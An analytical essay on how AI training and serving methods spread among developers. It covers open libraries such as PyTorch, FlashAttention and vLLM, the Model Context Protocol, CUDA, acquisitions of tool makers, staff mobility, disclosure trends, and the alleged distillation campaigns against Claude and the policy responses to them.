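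A large system also takes longer to copy, and the leader keeps improving it in the meantime, so a rival stays behind unless it learns to make its own improvements.

The owner of a system can also sell access to it. IBM used to include software and services in the price of its computers, but in 1969 it announced that it would charge for many of them separately, which helped an independent software industry grow. Amazon learned to run large computer systems for its own shop, and in 2006 it began renting computing and storage to other companies, including some of its competitors. Few of those customers could have built such a system themselves, and they used it on terms that Amazon set.

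## What common AI tools carry between teams, and who controls them

A software library can carry a new method to thousands of teams, including many that couldn't have built it themselves. PyTorch is the most widely used AI framework. Meta (2025) reports that PyTorch is used for 63 percent of the models people train and 70 percent of research implementations. When someone adds a faster routine to PyTorch, its users can get it by installing an update.

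### FlashAttention

A transformer calculates how much each token in a text should draw on every other token, a step called attention. A text of *N* tokens requires *N* × *N* scores, so 8,192 tokens produce about 67 million scores, which fill 134 megabytes. Each layer of a model usually runs dozens of these calculations in parallel. Until 2022, most code wrote all the scores to the chip's main memory and then read them back, so the chip spent much of its time waiting for data.

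In May 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford University published FlashAttention, which avoids storing the whole table. Attention gives each token a weighted average of values from the other tokens:

output = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

The chip can add up the top and the bottom a few tokens at a time. Suppose four tokens have weights of 1, 3, 4 and 2 and values of 10, 20, 30 and 5. After the first two tokens the running totals are 70 and 4. The other two add 130 and 6. Dividing 200 by 10 gives 20, the same answer as the old method, and the chip never needed all four weights at once. (The real code also rescales the totals as it goes, to stop the numbers growing too large.)

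In Dao's tests, GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with Hugging Face's widely used code. The gain over the best existing code was smaller, about 15 percent for BERT. The method changes only the order of the arithmetic, so users didn't have to worry that it would make their models worse.

By November 2022, Nvidia was using techniques from FlashAttention in its entry to an industry speed contest. According to a later PyTorch account, most other teams had to find the code and install it as a separate package. They no longer had to after 15 March 2023, less than ten months after the FlashAttention paper, when the PyTorch (2023) team released version 2.0 with a built-in attention function. The function picks the fastest method available on the user's chip, and programs written for PyTorch's older transformer code can benefit without any changes. PyTorch's *Accelerating Large Language Models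 with Accelerated Transformers* reports that the time to process one batch of training text with a small GPT model fell from about 143 to 113 milliseconds. That is a compute factor of about 1.27, available free to all PyTorch users.

Dao's second version, from July 2023, was about twice as fast as the first. PyTorch added it in January 2024 (PyTorch, 2024), so this time the delay was about six months.

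But a new chip can make public code inefficient again. On Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in late 2022, the second version of FlashAttention used only about 35 percent of the chip's capacity. A third version, which raised this to as much as 75 percent, didn't come out until July 2024. In the meantime, a company with its own specialists could have written more efficient code. Dao presented a fourth version, for Nvidia's next generation of chips, in August 2025, and work on other suppliers' hardware continues. In January 2026 PyTorch published an account by Intel engineers of how they had tuned FlexAttention, PyTorch's tool for writing new kinds of attention, for Intel's chips.

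### vLLM

A second widely shared improvement concerns the cost of running a model after training. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the software that runs it stores some numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. For OPT-13B, a model Meta released in 2022, each token takes

2 × 5,120 × 40 × 2 bytes = about 800 kilobytes,

because there are two lists of 5,120 numbers in each of 40 layers, and each number takes two bytes. A conversation of 2,048 tokens therefore needs about 1.7 gigabytes. Earlier software reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest conversation the model could handle. If the conversation ended after 200 tokens, nine-tenths of that memory went to waste.

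Woosuk Kwon, Zhuohan Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that in earlier systems only 20 to 38 percent of the reserved memory held useful data. Their method, PagedAttention, adapts a technique from operating systems. It assigns memory in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and keeps a table of where each conversation's blocks are, so a conversation wastes at most 15 tokens' worth of memory. With less waste, a chip can serve more people at once. At the same delay, the group's library, vLLM, handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems.

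The group released vLLM in June 2023 and its paper in September. Hugging Face added PagedAttention to its own serving software within weeks, and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM library, released that October, used the same idea. Because competitors could rebuild the method, even people who never installed vLLM benefited from it. In January 2026 some of vLLM's creators founded Inferact to build a business around it. The library now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, which, according to daily.dev, also hosts the training library DeepSpeed and Ray, a program for spreading work over many machines.

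### The Model Context Protocol

A language model can look up a customer's order only if somebody has connected it to the shop's records. Connecting ten AI applications to a hundred other programs might take 1,000 separate connectors. If they all use a common format, each application and program has to support it only once, for a total of 110 implementations.

Anthropic published such a format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. The owner of a program runs a small server that lists the actions the program offers and the information each one needs. An AI application passes this list to its model, and when the model chooses an action, the application sends the request to the server. OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, and Google DeepMind followed in April. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a new foundation that it set up with OpenAI and the payments company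 Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. By then Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers.

The saving in connectors is a calculation and doesn't measure how much more work anyone got done. But MCP did remove a possible advantage, because a company that builds a connector for Claude can also use it with ChatGPT. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can easily keep customers by having more connectors.

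### What a library leaves out

No frontier developer wanted to keep any of these three improvements secret. Academics, who build careers on published work, produced two of them, and MCP was of little use to Anthropic unless other companies adopted it. The cases are good evidence that an improvement can spread within months once it is released, but they don't show how many improvements remain unreleased.

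Installing PyTorch doesn't give a team training data or the settings that will keep a large training run stable. In 2022 Meta published an unusually frank log of how it had trained the largest OPT model on 992 chips. Over two months, its engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and took more than 100 machines out of service. When training became unstable, they often went back to an earlier saved version and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Anyone could download the framework Meta was using, but they would still have to work out when to make these changes.

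Experience with large clusters is even harder to build into a shared tool. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a team with 64 chips would have about one interruption a month and could restart by hand with little trouble. With 100,000 chips, there would be one about every half hour. A small team therefore has little reason to develop the software and habits that a large one can't work without, and little chance to test them.

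Companies also keep private versions of public libraries. PyTorch's licence lets anyone change the code without publishing the changes. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) reports that Meta works from an internal copy, and that the public version is technically a mirror of it. In April 2025 DeepSeek said that the software it used to run its models had started more than a year earlier as a copy of vLLM, a public library. Starting from vLLM had saved DeepSeek a lot of work, but its improvements didn't automatically reach other vLLM users. DeepSeek had changed the code so much to suit its own models and cluster that other people would have found it hard to use, so it offered to release separate pieces instead.

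Other frontier developers also seem to build private code on a public base. OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard framework in 2020, and two years later Meta listed it among the companies whose research and products depended on PyTorch. Google uses JAX, which it also gives away. xAI said in 2023 that it had trained its first Grok model with JAX and custom Rust software, and DeepSeek trained V3 with an in-house framework. These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders can't tell how much of the code is private or how much better it is. But a rival that wants to match the private code has to employ people who could write something similar, as Cohen and Levinthal argued about learning from others' research.

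### Why companies give tools away

A company can profit from giving away a tool that increases demand for something else it sells. Nvidia gives away software that makes its chips more useful. Meta sells advertising, so it loses little when other companies use PyTorch. Mark Zuckerberg made the same argument for open-weight models in a 2024 essay. He wrote that Meta doesn't rely on selling access to its models, and that he didn't want it to depend on a competitor's closed platform. He also pointed out that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data centre designs, because suppliers then standardised on them.

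Releasing free tools also helps companies hire. An engineer who learned PyTorch at university can be useful at Meta from the first week, and researchers like jobs where the public can see their work.

Outsiders may also improve the tool. Yue and Nagle counted the changes made to PyTorch up to 2024 and found that Meta's employees had contributed 71 percent of them, other companies' employees 18 percent, and everyone else most of the rest. Meta's managers have said they invested in PyTorch to influence the technology's direction.

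*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines software that companies have donated to non-profit foundations. It notes that press releases about these donations tend to celebrate the benefits for research and leave out the commercial incentives.

In von Hippel's model, firms trade know-how when they would gain little by keeping it exclusive. This suggests that companies will release a convention for connecting AI to other programs but probably not a method for choosing training data. If so, free tools will mostly contain what developers don't mind their competitors having.

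### What happened when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. Anyone could already use and change the code, so the move changed only who would decide its future. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the founding board, according to the Linux Foundation. Yue and Nagle used the change to study whether companies contribute more to a free tool when no single company controls it.

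They expected the answer to depend on what a company had at stake. A chip maker has to write special code to make PyTorch run well on its chips. If Meta had stopped supporting that code, the work would have been wasted, and fear of this might have kept the chip maker from doing it. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A company that only builds applications with PyTorch runs less risk, because it just needs the usual commands to keep working.

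The researchers collected records on 4,138 people who contributed to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023 and identified their employers from email addresses and online profiles. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because Meta had begun to approach some companies privately. Their regression estimates imply the following shares of contributors active in an average month.

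| Employer | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| All other companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other companies except chip makers | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| None known, or a university | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Chip makers' participation roughly doubled, and participation by all outside companies rose by about a third. The draft gives increases of 47 and 26 percent, mainly because it divides by the later level instead of the earlier one. The increase for chip makers is statistically significant, but the later increase for outside companies as a whole is not.

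A company has less reason to invest in a project once it gives up control. Meta's participation rose during the transition and then dropped sharply, partly because some of its most senior contributors left the project. Compared with unaffiliated contributors, Meta's decline is not statistically significant over the whole period, but it is if the comparison starts later. Overall activity in the project increased very little.

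OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after control of PyTorch changed, and the excitement might have led chip makers to contribute more anyway. To check this, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, Google's competing framework, where control hadn't changed. Chip makers didn't increase their contributions there relative to other companies. A seat on the PyTorch board didn't explain the increase either, because Microsoft and Amazon had seats from the start and didn't contribute more.

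Nvidia was the only chip maker whose contributions to PyTorch fell. Yue and Nagle suggest that Meta had never posed much of a threat to Nvidia, because so many PyTorch users ran Nvidia chips that dropping support for them was not a realistic option.

The study covers only one change of control, which affected everyone working on PyTorch at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. It also counts contributions without measuring their usefulness. Still, the contrast between chip makers and other companies is what the hold-up explanation predicts, and the comparison with TensorFlow makes the most obvious alternative less likely. The results suggest that a company can limit what others contribute to a shared tool without restricting what they take from it.

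### CUDA

PyTorch's new contributors were trying to make it work well on chips other than Nvidia's, and the main obstacle was CUDA, the software that programs use to run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006 and gives it away, but most of the code is closed and it runs only on Nvidia's hardware. PyTorch users may never write CUDA code themselves, but PyTorch commands usually call Nvidia's libraries. Nearly all AI developers use CUDA, though Google trains its main models on chips of its own design.

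In December 2024, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis tested how much this software mattered. According to its specifications, AMD's MI300X chip could do about a third more operations per second than Nvidia's H100, but in a basic test of matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, it did about 14 percent fewer. SemiAnalysis blamed much of the difference on AMD's software, which needed a lot of help from AMD's engineers to work properly. AMD has since improved the software, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD chips to use six gigawatts of power.

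CUDA narrows the gaps between AI developers but helps protect Nvidia's lead over other chip makers. Every developer that buys Nvidia's chips gets the same libraries. The more code developers write for those libraries, the harder it becomes for another chip maker to win them over. Nvidia's licence also forbids reverse-engineering the output of its tools to run it on other companies' chips.

Developers can get around CUDA by writing in a language that works on several kinds of chip. OpenAI released one, Triton, in 2021, and PyTorch 2.0 built it into its standard way of speeding up programs. PyTorch has since added Helion, a language for writing code that runs fast on different hardware. Such code still needs adjusting for each chip, which used to take a specialist or a long automatic search. In June 2026 PyTorch described a way to cut that search from minutes to seconds by having a language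 model guide it. If this works well in general, CUDA will protect Nvidia less, because its advantage is partly years of adjustments that other chip makers haven't had time to make.

### When a company buys the toolmaker

AI companies have also begun to buy the makers of tools that their competitors use. In December 2025 Anthropic bought Bun, whose software runs JavaScript programs, including Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Astral, which makes popular tools for installing Python libraries and checking Python code. Most AI research code is written in Python, so OpenAI's competitors probably use Astral's tools. Nvidia bought SchedMD, the main developer of Slurm, a program that allocates work on many of the world's largest computer clusters. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. In each case the buyer promised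 to keep the software, or Hugging Face's site, open.

The owner of an open-source tool can do little to take back what it has already released. Under the usual licences, anyone may keep using the old version and develop it further as a separate project, known as a fork. The database company Redis adopted a more restrictive licence in March 2024, and eight days later a group that included Amazon and Google announced a fork called Valkey. Redis went back to an open-source licence the following year.

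Hugging Face itself has tried something similar. In July 2023, just after adding PagedAttention to its serving software, it restricted the software's licence so that other companies couldn't freely sell it as a service. It reversed the decision in April 2024. By then vLLM was an attractive free alternative, which limited what Hugging Face could do with its own program even without a fork. Hugging Face eventually stopped developing the program and recommended vLLM and other rivals.

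Forking a large project takes a lot of work, though. In the roughly four months between PyTorch versions 2.1 and 2.2, 521 people made 3,628 changes, or about 30 a day. A company with its own copy would have to merge, test and repair changes at that rate or let its version fall behind. A fork is a credible threat when several large users would share the work, as they did with Valkey, but it is much less useful to a small team.

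An owner can also favour itself while keeping its code open. Hugging Face's libraries run on chips from AMD, Intel and Google as well as Nvidia's. Nvidia could leave all the code public and put less effort into the parts that help its competitors. If Yue and Nagle are right about hold-up, other chip makers may now be more reluctant to invest in those libraries, whatever Nvidia intends. The PyTorch Foundation offers more protection against such favouritism. Its new director promises in OpenInfra's *Stewardship, Not Ownership* to run it "without privileging any single contributor, vendor, or use case", and several of Nvidia's competitors sit on the board that can hold him to that promise.

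Nobody can fork Hugging Face's website the way they can fork its libraries, because the website is a service. Users can download the open-weight models stored there and host them elsewhere, and Alibaba already runs a similar site called ModelScope. But a great many programs fetch models from Hugging Face by name, and their owners would have to change those programs to use another site.

### Renting a tool from a competitor

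AI coding assistants are shared tools that most users can only rent. They had already spread widely, though unevenly, two years ago. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to contributions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In December 2024, AI wrote about 30 percent of the Python functions from American contributors and 12 percent of those from Chinese contributors. The Chinese figure may be unrepresentative because many programmers there use a different site.

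These assistants may also help other tools spread. Among programmers, using AI for 30 percent of their code was associated with adopting about 2 percent more new libraries, though the study can't establish that AI was the cause.

Companies that rent AI models from a supplier risk losing access to them, as events in August 2026 showed. Cursor, a popular code editor, let its users choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. On 14 August the rocket company SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI earlier in the year, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks later, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the final date and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time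 to cancel after Cursor changed owners.

OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated its terms. Competition was also an obvious consideration, though OpenAI didn't mention it. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had released a model together in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). The article also pointed out that European rules on switching cloud providers protect a customer who leaves a supplier but not one whose supplier leaves. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, told users that the company had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", tbreak reported.

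OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor, now called Grok Build, offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, which Cursor had expected not to get. In return, the agreement strengthens protections around how SpaceX can use the models and what they produce. The companies haven't disclosed what these protections are or, according to Reuters, the financial terms.

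Nobody outside the two companies knows why OpenAI changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data-centre space to OpenAI. Competition between suppliers probably mattered as well. Within hours of OpenAI's notice in August, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext. If OpenAI had left, many of Cursor's users would have kept working with a competitor's model.

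Cursor's users could also keep OpenAI's existing models by paying OpenAI directly and connecting their accounts to the editor. OpenAI could most easily deny Cursor its newest model, and it said in August that it would. A developer that rents out its models can therefore impose a lag on a customer that has become a rival, but the rival can shorten the lag by going to another supplier whose model is nearly as good.

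## How methods spread when developers try to keep them private

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, but said very little about how it had trained the model. OpenAI explained that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns good scores. Charts showed that o1's results improved with more of this training and with more time to think before each answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. But OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the practice tasks or the size of the model. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest.

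DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI introduced o1. On 20 January 2025, about four months after o1's debut, it released the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper on how it had trained them. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems, about the same as the latest version of o1. But OpenAI had already announced o3 in December, and that model scored 96.7 percent.

### What DeepSeek needed to know

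The central procedure in DeepSeek's paper is simple. The model answers a question several times, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. Each answer then gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning that led to the right answer more likely and the rest less likely. DeepSeek first applied this method to the base version of V3 without any worked examples to imitate, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. R1 itself started from a few thousand worked examples and had several further rounds of training.

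Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement that using a lot of compute for this kind of training produced good results. Knowing that alone helps a company choose between research directions. But DeepSeek had published the formula above in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. In 2022, researchers at Google and Stanford had shown that models do better when they write out their steps and when they train on their own successful attempts. So DeepSeek probably learned from o1 how far to push a method it already had.

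Copying o1's answers would have helped less, because OpenAI hid the reasoning behind them. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately train on OpenAI's output, although the web pages it collected for V3 contained some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said he couldn't be certain of this, but that other teams' replications suggested the recipe worked well enough without copying. But Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes an advisory in which American security agencies claim that DeepSeek used American models to help train both V3 and R1.

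Former OpenAI employees are an unlikely source of DeepSeek's methods. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution looked up the careers of DeepSeek's researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

Alibaba and Google also released early reasoning models by the end of 2024, before DeepSeek's paper came out. Developers with enough chips and experience evidently worked out the method on their own within about three months, and the paper made more difference to those who lacked the chips or experience.

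### From a paper to a library

By the end of January 2025, Hugging Face had added DeepSeek's algorithm to TRL, its free library for adapting language models. A group at Berkeley used the same approach to teach a small model an arithmetic puzzle for about $30.

But DeepSeek had not released its training code or data. When researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the algorithm to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, it scored only 30 percent on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47 percent for the same model. The researchers had to work out what the paper had left out. One problem was in the formula. If a model gets all four attempts at a question right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. After several other repairs had raised the score to 42 percent, replacing such questions with more informative ones raised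 it to 50 percent.

The missing details delayed the group, a capable team, by less than two months. In March 2025 it published its system, called DAPO, with code and data, so anyone could then download those details.

### How much developers now withhold

The R1 recipe spread because DeepSeek chose to publish it, but other companies have become less willing to publish their methods. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to get approval from more people. One researcher told the newspaper that he couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Six months is longer than rivals took to match o1. But an embargo may lead some researchers to leave for a company that lets them publish.

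*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Of these, 34 concern the data, labour, compute and methods behind a company's main model, 30 the model itself, and 36 how people use it. A company earns a point for each question it answers well enough. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

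The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a year, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between 2 and 6 points. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute, and how people use their models.

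The average may have fallen partly because the questions and the list of companies changed. Much of what the index counts, such as water consumption or protection for whistleblowers, would be useless to a competitor. But a few companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the training compute of its 2024 model but withheld the figure a year later.

The index also shows that open weights reveal little about method. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged just 30 points.

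### What people take with them

A researcher who changes jobs can fill in much of what a paper omits. Suppose a team has ten plausible ways to stabilise a training run, only one works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them one at a time would take five and a half months on average. A new colleague who remembers which one worked at their last job would reduce that to one month.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to map the movement of AI workers among more than 16,000 American companies. They related each company's output to the AI investments of the firms it had hired from, allowing for its own labour and capital. Companies gained substantially from these hires. The effect was two to three times as large as for traditional information technology, after an adjustment for the number of workers involved.

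Hires from firms that had few layers of management and routinely ran rapid experiments raised productivity significantly, while hires from other firms brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues think the first kind of firm produces generalists who understand how a model fits into a business and can use that understanding elsewhere.

Companies that hire well may be better run in other ways, though the researchers tried to rule this out by using differences in how states enforce non-compete agreements. Most of the companies they studied also use AI rather than build frontier models, so the results are weak evidence of how much of OpenAI's method an engineer takes to a new employer. Frontier developers think such people are valuable. Meta reportedly offered some researchers between $200 million and $500 million in 2025, and it hired several who had worked on o1. It evidently didn't think more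 staff was always better, because it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division that October.

Most American frontier developers are headquartered in California, which has refused to enforce non-compete clauses since 1872. Since 2024 the state has also treated clauses signed elsewhere as void. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in 2006 that computer industry workers changed employers more often in California than in other states. They found no such difference in other industries, so the law may matter most where firms are already eager to hire from each other.

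Britain allows non-compete clauses, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind used them to keep some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year on full pay. A year's delay would have made a researcher's knowledge of o1's method nearly useless, because the R1 recipe was public by then.

### Trade secrets in court

Employees in California may leave with what they know, but not with their employer's files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its clusters while he was setting up a business in China. Google discovered this in late 2023. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

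Cases against the company that hires someone are harder to win than cases against the employee. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had recruited its engineers to obtain code and details of how xAI runs its data centres. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it described the departing employees' actions but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to file a revised version.

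An employer can do better in court with strong evidence that someone took particular files. The self-driving car company Waymo accused a former engineer of taking thousands of documents before he joined Uber, and Uber settled in 2018, after a year of litigation, for shares worth about $245 million. Courts can punish theft or award compensation, but even with strong evidence they work too slowly to protect a method that rivals may rediscover in three months.

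### What distillation can copy

A company can keep its papers and files private and retain its staff, yet still reveal a good deal through its product. In Senate testimony, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) traced distillation to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech systems. In the original form, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigns to every possible answer. If the teacher assigns a photograph a 70 percent probability of showing a dog, 25 percent a wolf and 5 percent a car, the student learns that dogs look more like wolves than like cars, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone.

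Companies that rent out language models usually supply only the text of the answer, so outsiders train their own models on that text. According to Toner, making such synthetic training data is now a common use of distillation. Companies routinely do it with their own models, and many regard it as legitimate for academics who aren't building a competing product.

In an early experiment in 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated about 70 percent of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and on tests of knowledge and skill they had hardly improved except at tasks that the copied answers covered well.

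Copying works better when the student model already has most of the required knowledge and the teacher model's output includes its reasoning. DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score to 47 percent, while training on examples written by R1 raised it to 72.6 percent with far less computing. R1 itself scored 79.8 percent.

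A student model can sometimes overtake its teacher. Suppose the teacher has a 60 percent chance of solving each problem in a set, and its attempts are independent. After four attempts at each problem, it will have solved about 97 percent of them at least once. If a program can check the answers, the student's developer can train the student on only the correct ones, then add reinforcement learning. But this takes compute and good checking software, and it is difficult for tasks where answers are hard to check.

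Distillation is better at narrowing a follower's gap than at putting it ahead. If a leader uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and the follower needs three months to collect answers and train on them, the follower is at least five months behind. It can shorten that delay only by improving its own research. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train a Qwen model. They also warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

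### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models without permission. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to American officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

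| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | nearly 29 million | Software engineering, multi-step tasks |

Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new version within 24 hours. If this is accurate, it shows how quickly a follower can take advantage of a new release and how much it depends on such releases.

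Anthropic said it was highly confident in naming the companies, but it published a summary rather than the underlying records. It also competes with them and used the announcement to argue for export controls. None of the first three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot later denied that distillation explained the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credited a new architecture.

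Companies outside China also use the practice. In spring 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models in this way, and said that AI companies generally did it. An admission under oath by a company's owner is better evidence than a competitor's accusation, though he did not say how much xAI had gained.

### How much distillation contributed

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. The Straits Times reports that two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering,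 algorithms, data and model design had also mattered.

Distillation seems to matter mostly in the later stages of training. If each of the first 16.5 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, they would total 33 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too little to give a model its general knowledge, though developers fine-tune models on much smaller sets. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in the main fine-tuning stage for R1, so even 150,000 good ones could be useful there. But Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, judged in February that DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude were too few to affect its models much.

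The number of exchanges is also an uncertain measure of their value. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, which can support reinforcement learning without giving the student model anything to imitate. The count of 16.5 million exchanges leaves out later activity, such as the alleged Alibaba campaign. VOA reports that Anthropic said in September it had disrupted further efforts by several Chinese developers, including Z.AI and Moonshot.

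The advisory also states that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the value of the distilled data. That is a fair criticism if the allegation is true. Microsoft's apparent efficiency had a similar problem, because the count left out somebody else's compute. But the criticism doesn't show that DeepSeek's own methods were poor, since V3's mixture-of-experts design saves computing regardless of who wrote the training text.

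Tighter safeguards against distillation may have helped delay a large model in late 2026. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an anonymous person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better protection against distillation. Large models are often late for other reasons, though, and Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. Still, the account fits what Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA. He expected safeguards to slow intermediate releases, which depend on fine-tuning, and limits on computing power to do more damage to the large training runs behind flagship models.

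### Attempts to stop it

Anthropic responded by building software to detect suspicious patterns of use, checking some customers more carefully and sharing warning signs with other developers. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic added more safeguards in October, including limits on changing earlier parts of a conversation. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

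These measures can inconvenience honest customers. A programmer may want to read a model's full reasoning to find out where it went wrong, but that text is what a competitor would most like to copy. A supplier also cannot recall answers that customers already have.

Governments have argued about distillation more than they have regulated it. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities of "industrial-scale campaigns", and the Chinese embassy called the claim pure slander, PC Gamer reported. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounted to theft. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. After the September advisory, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*,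 China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and claimed that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Zhou noted that by mid-October Washington had not put any of the accused companies on its trade blacklist over distillation.

The strongest American measure was a Commerce Department rule on chips, which took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule removed an export control on model weights, which the previous administration had introduced and the current one had said it wouldn't enforce. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

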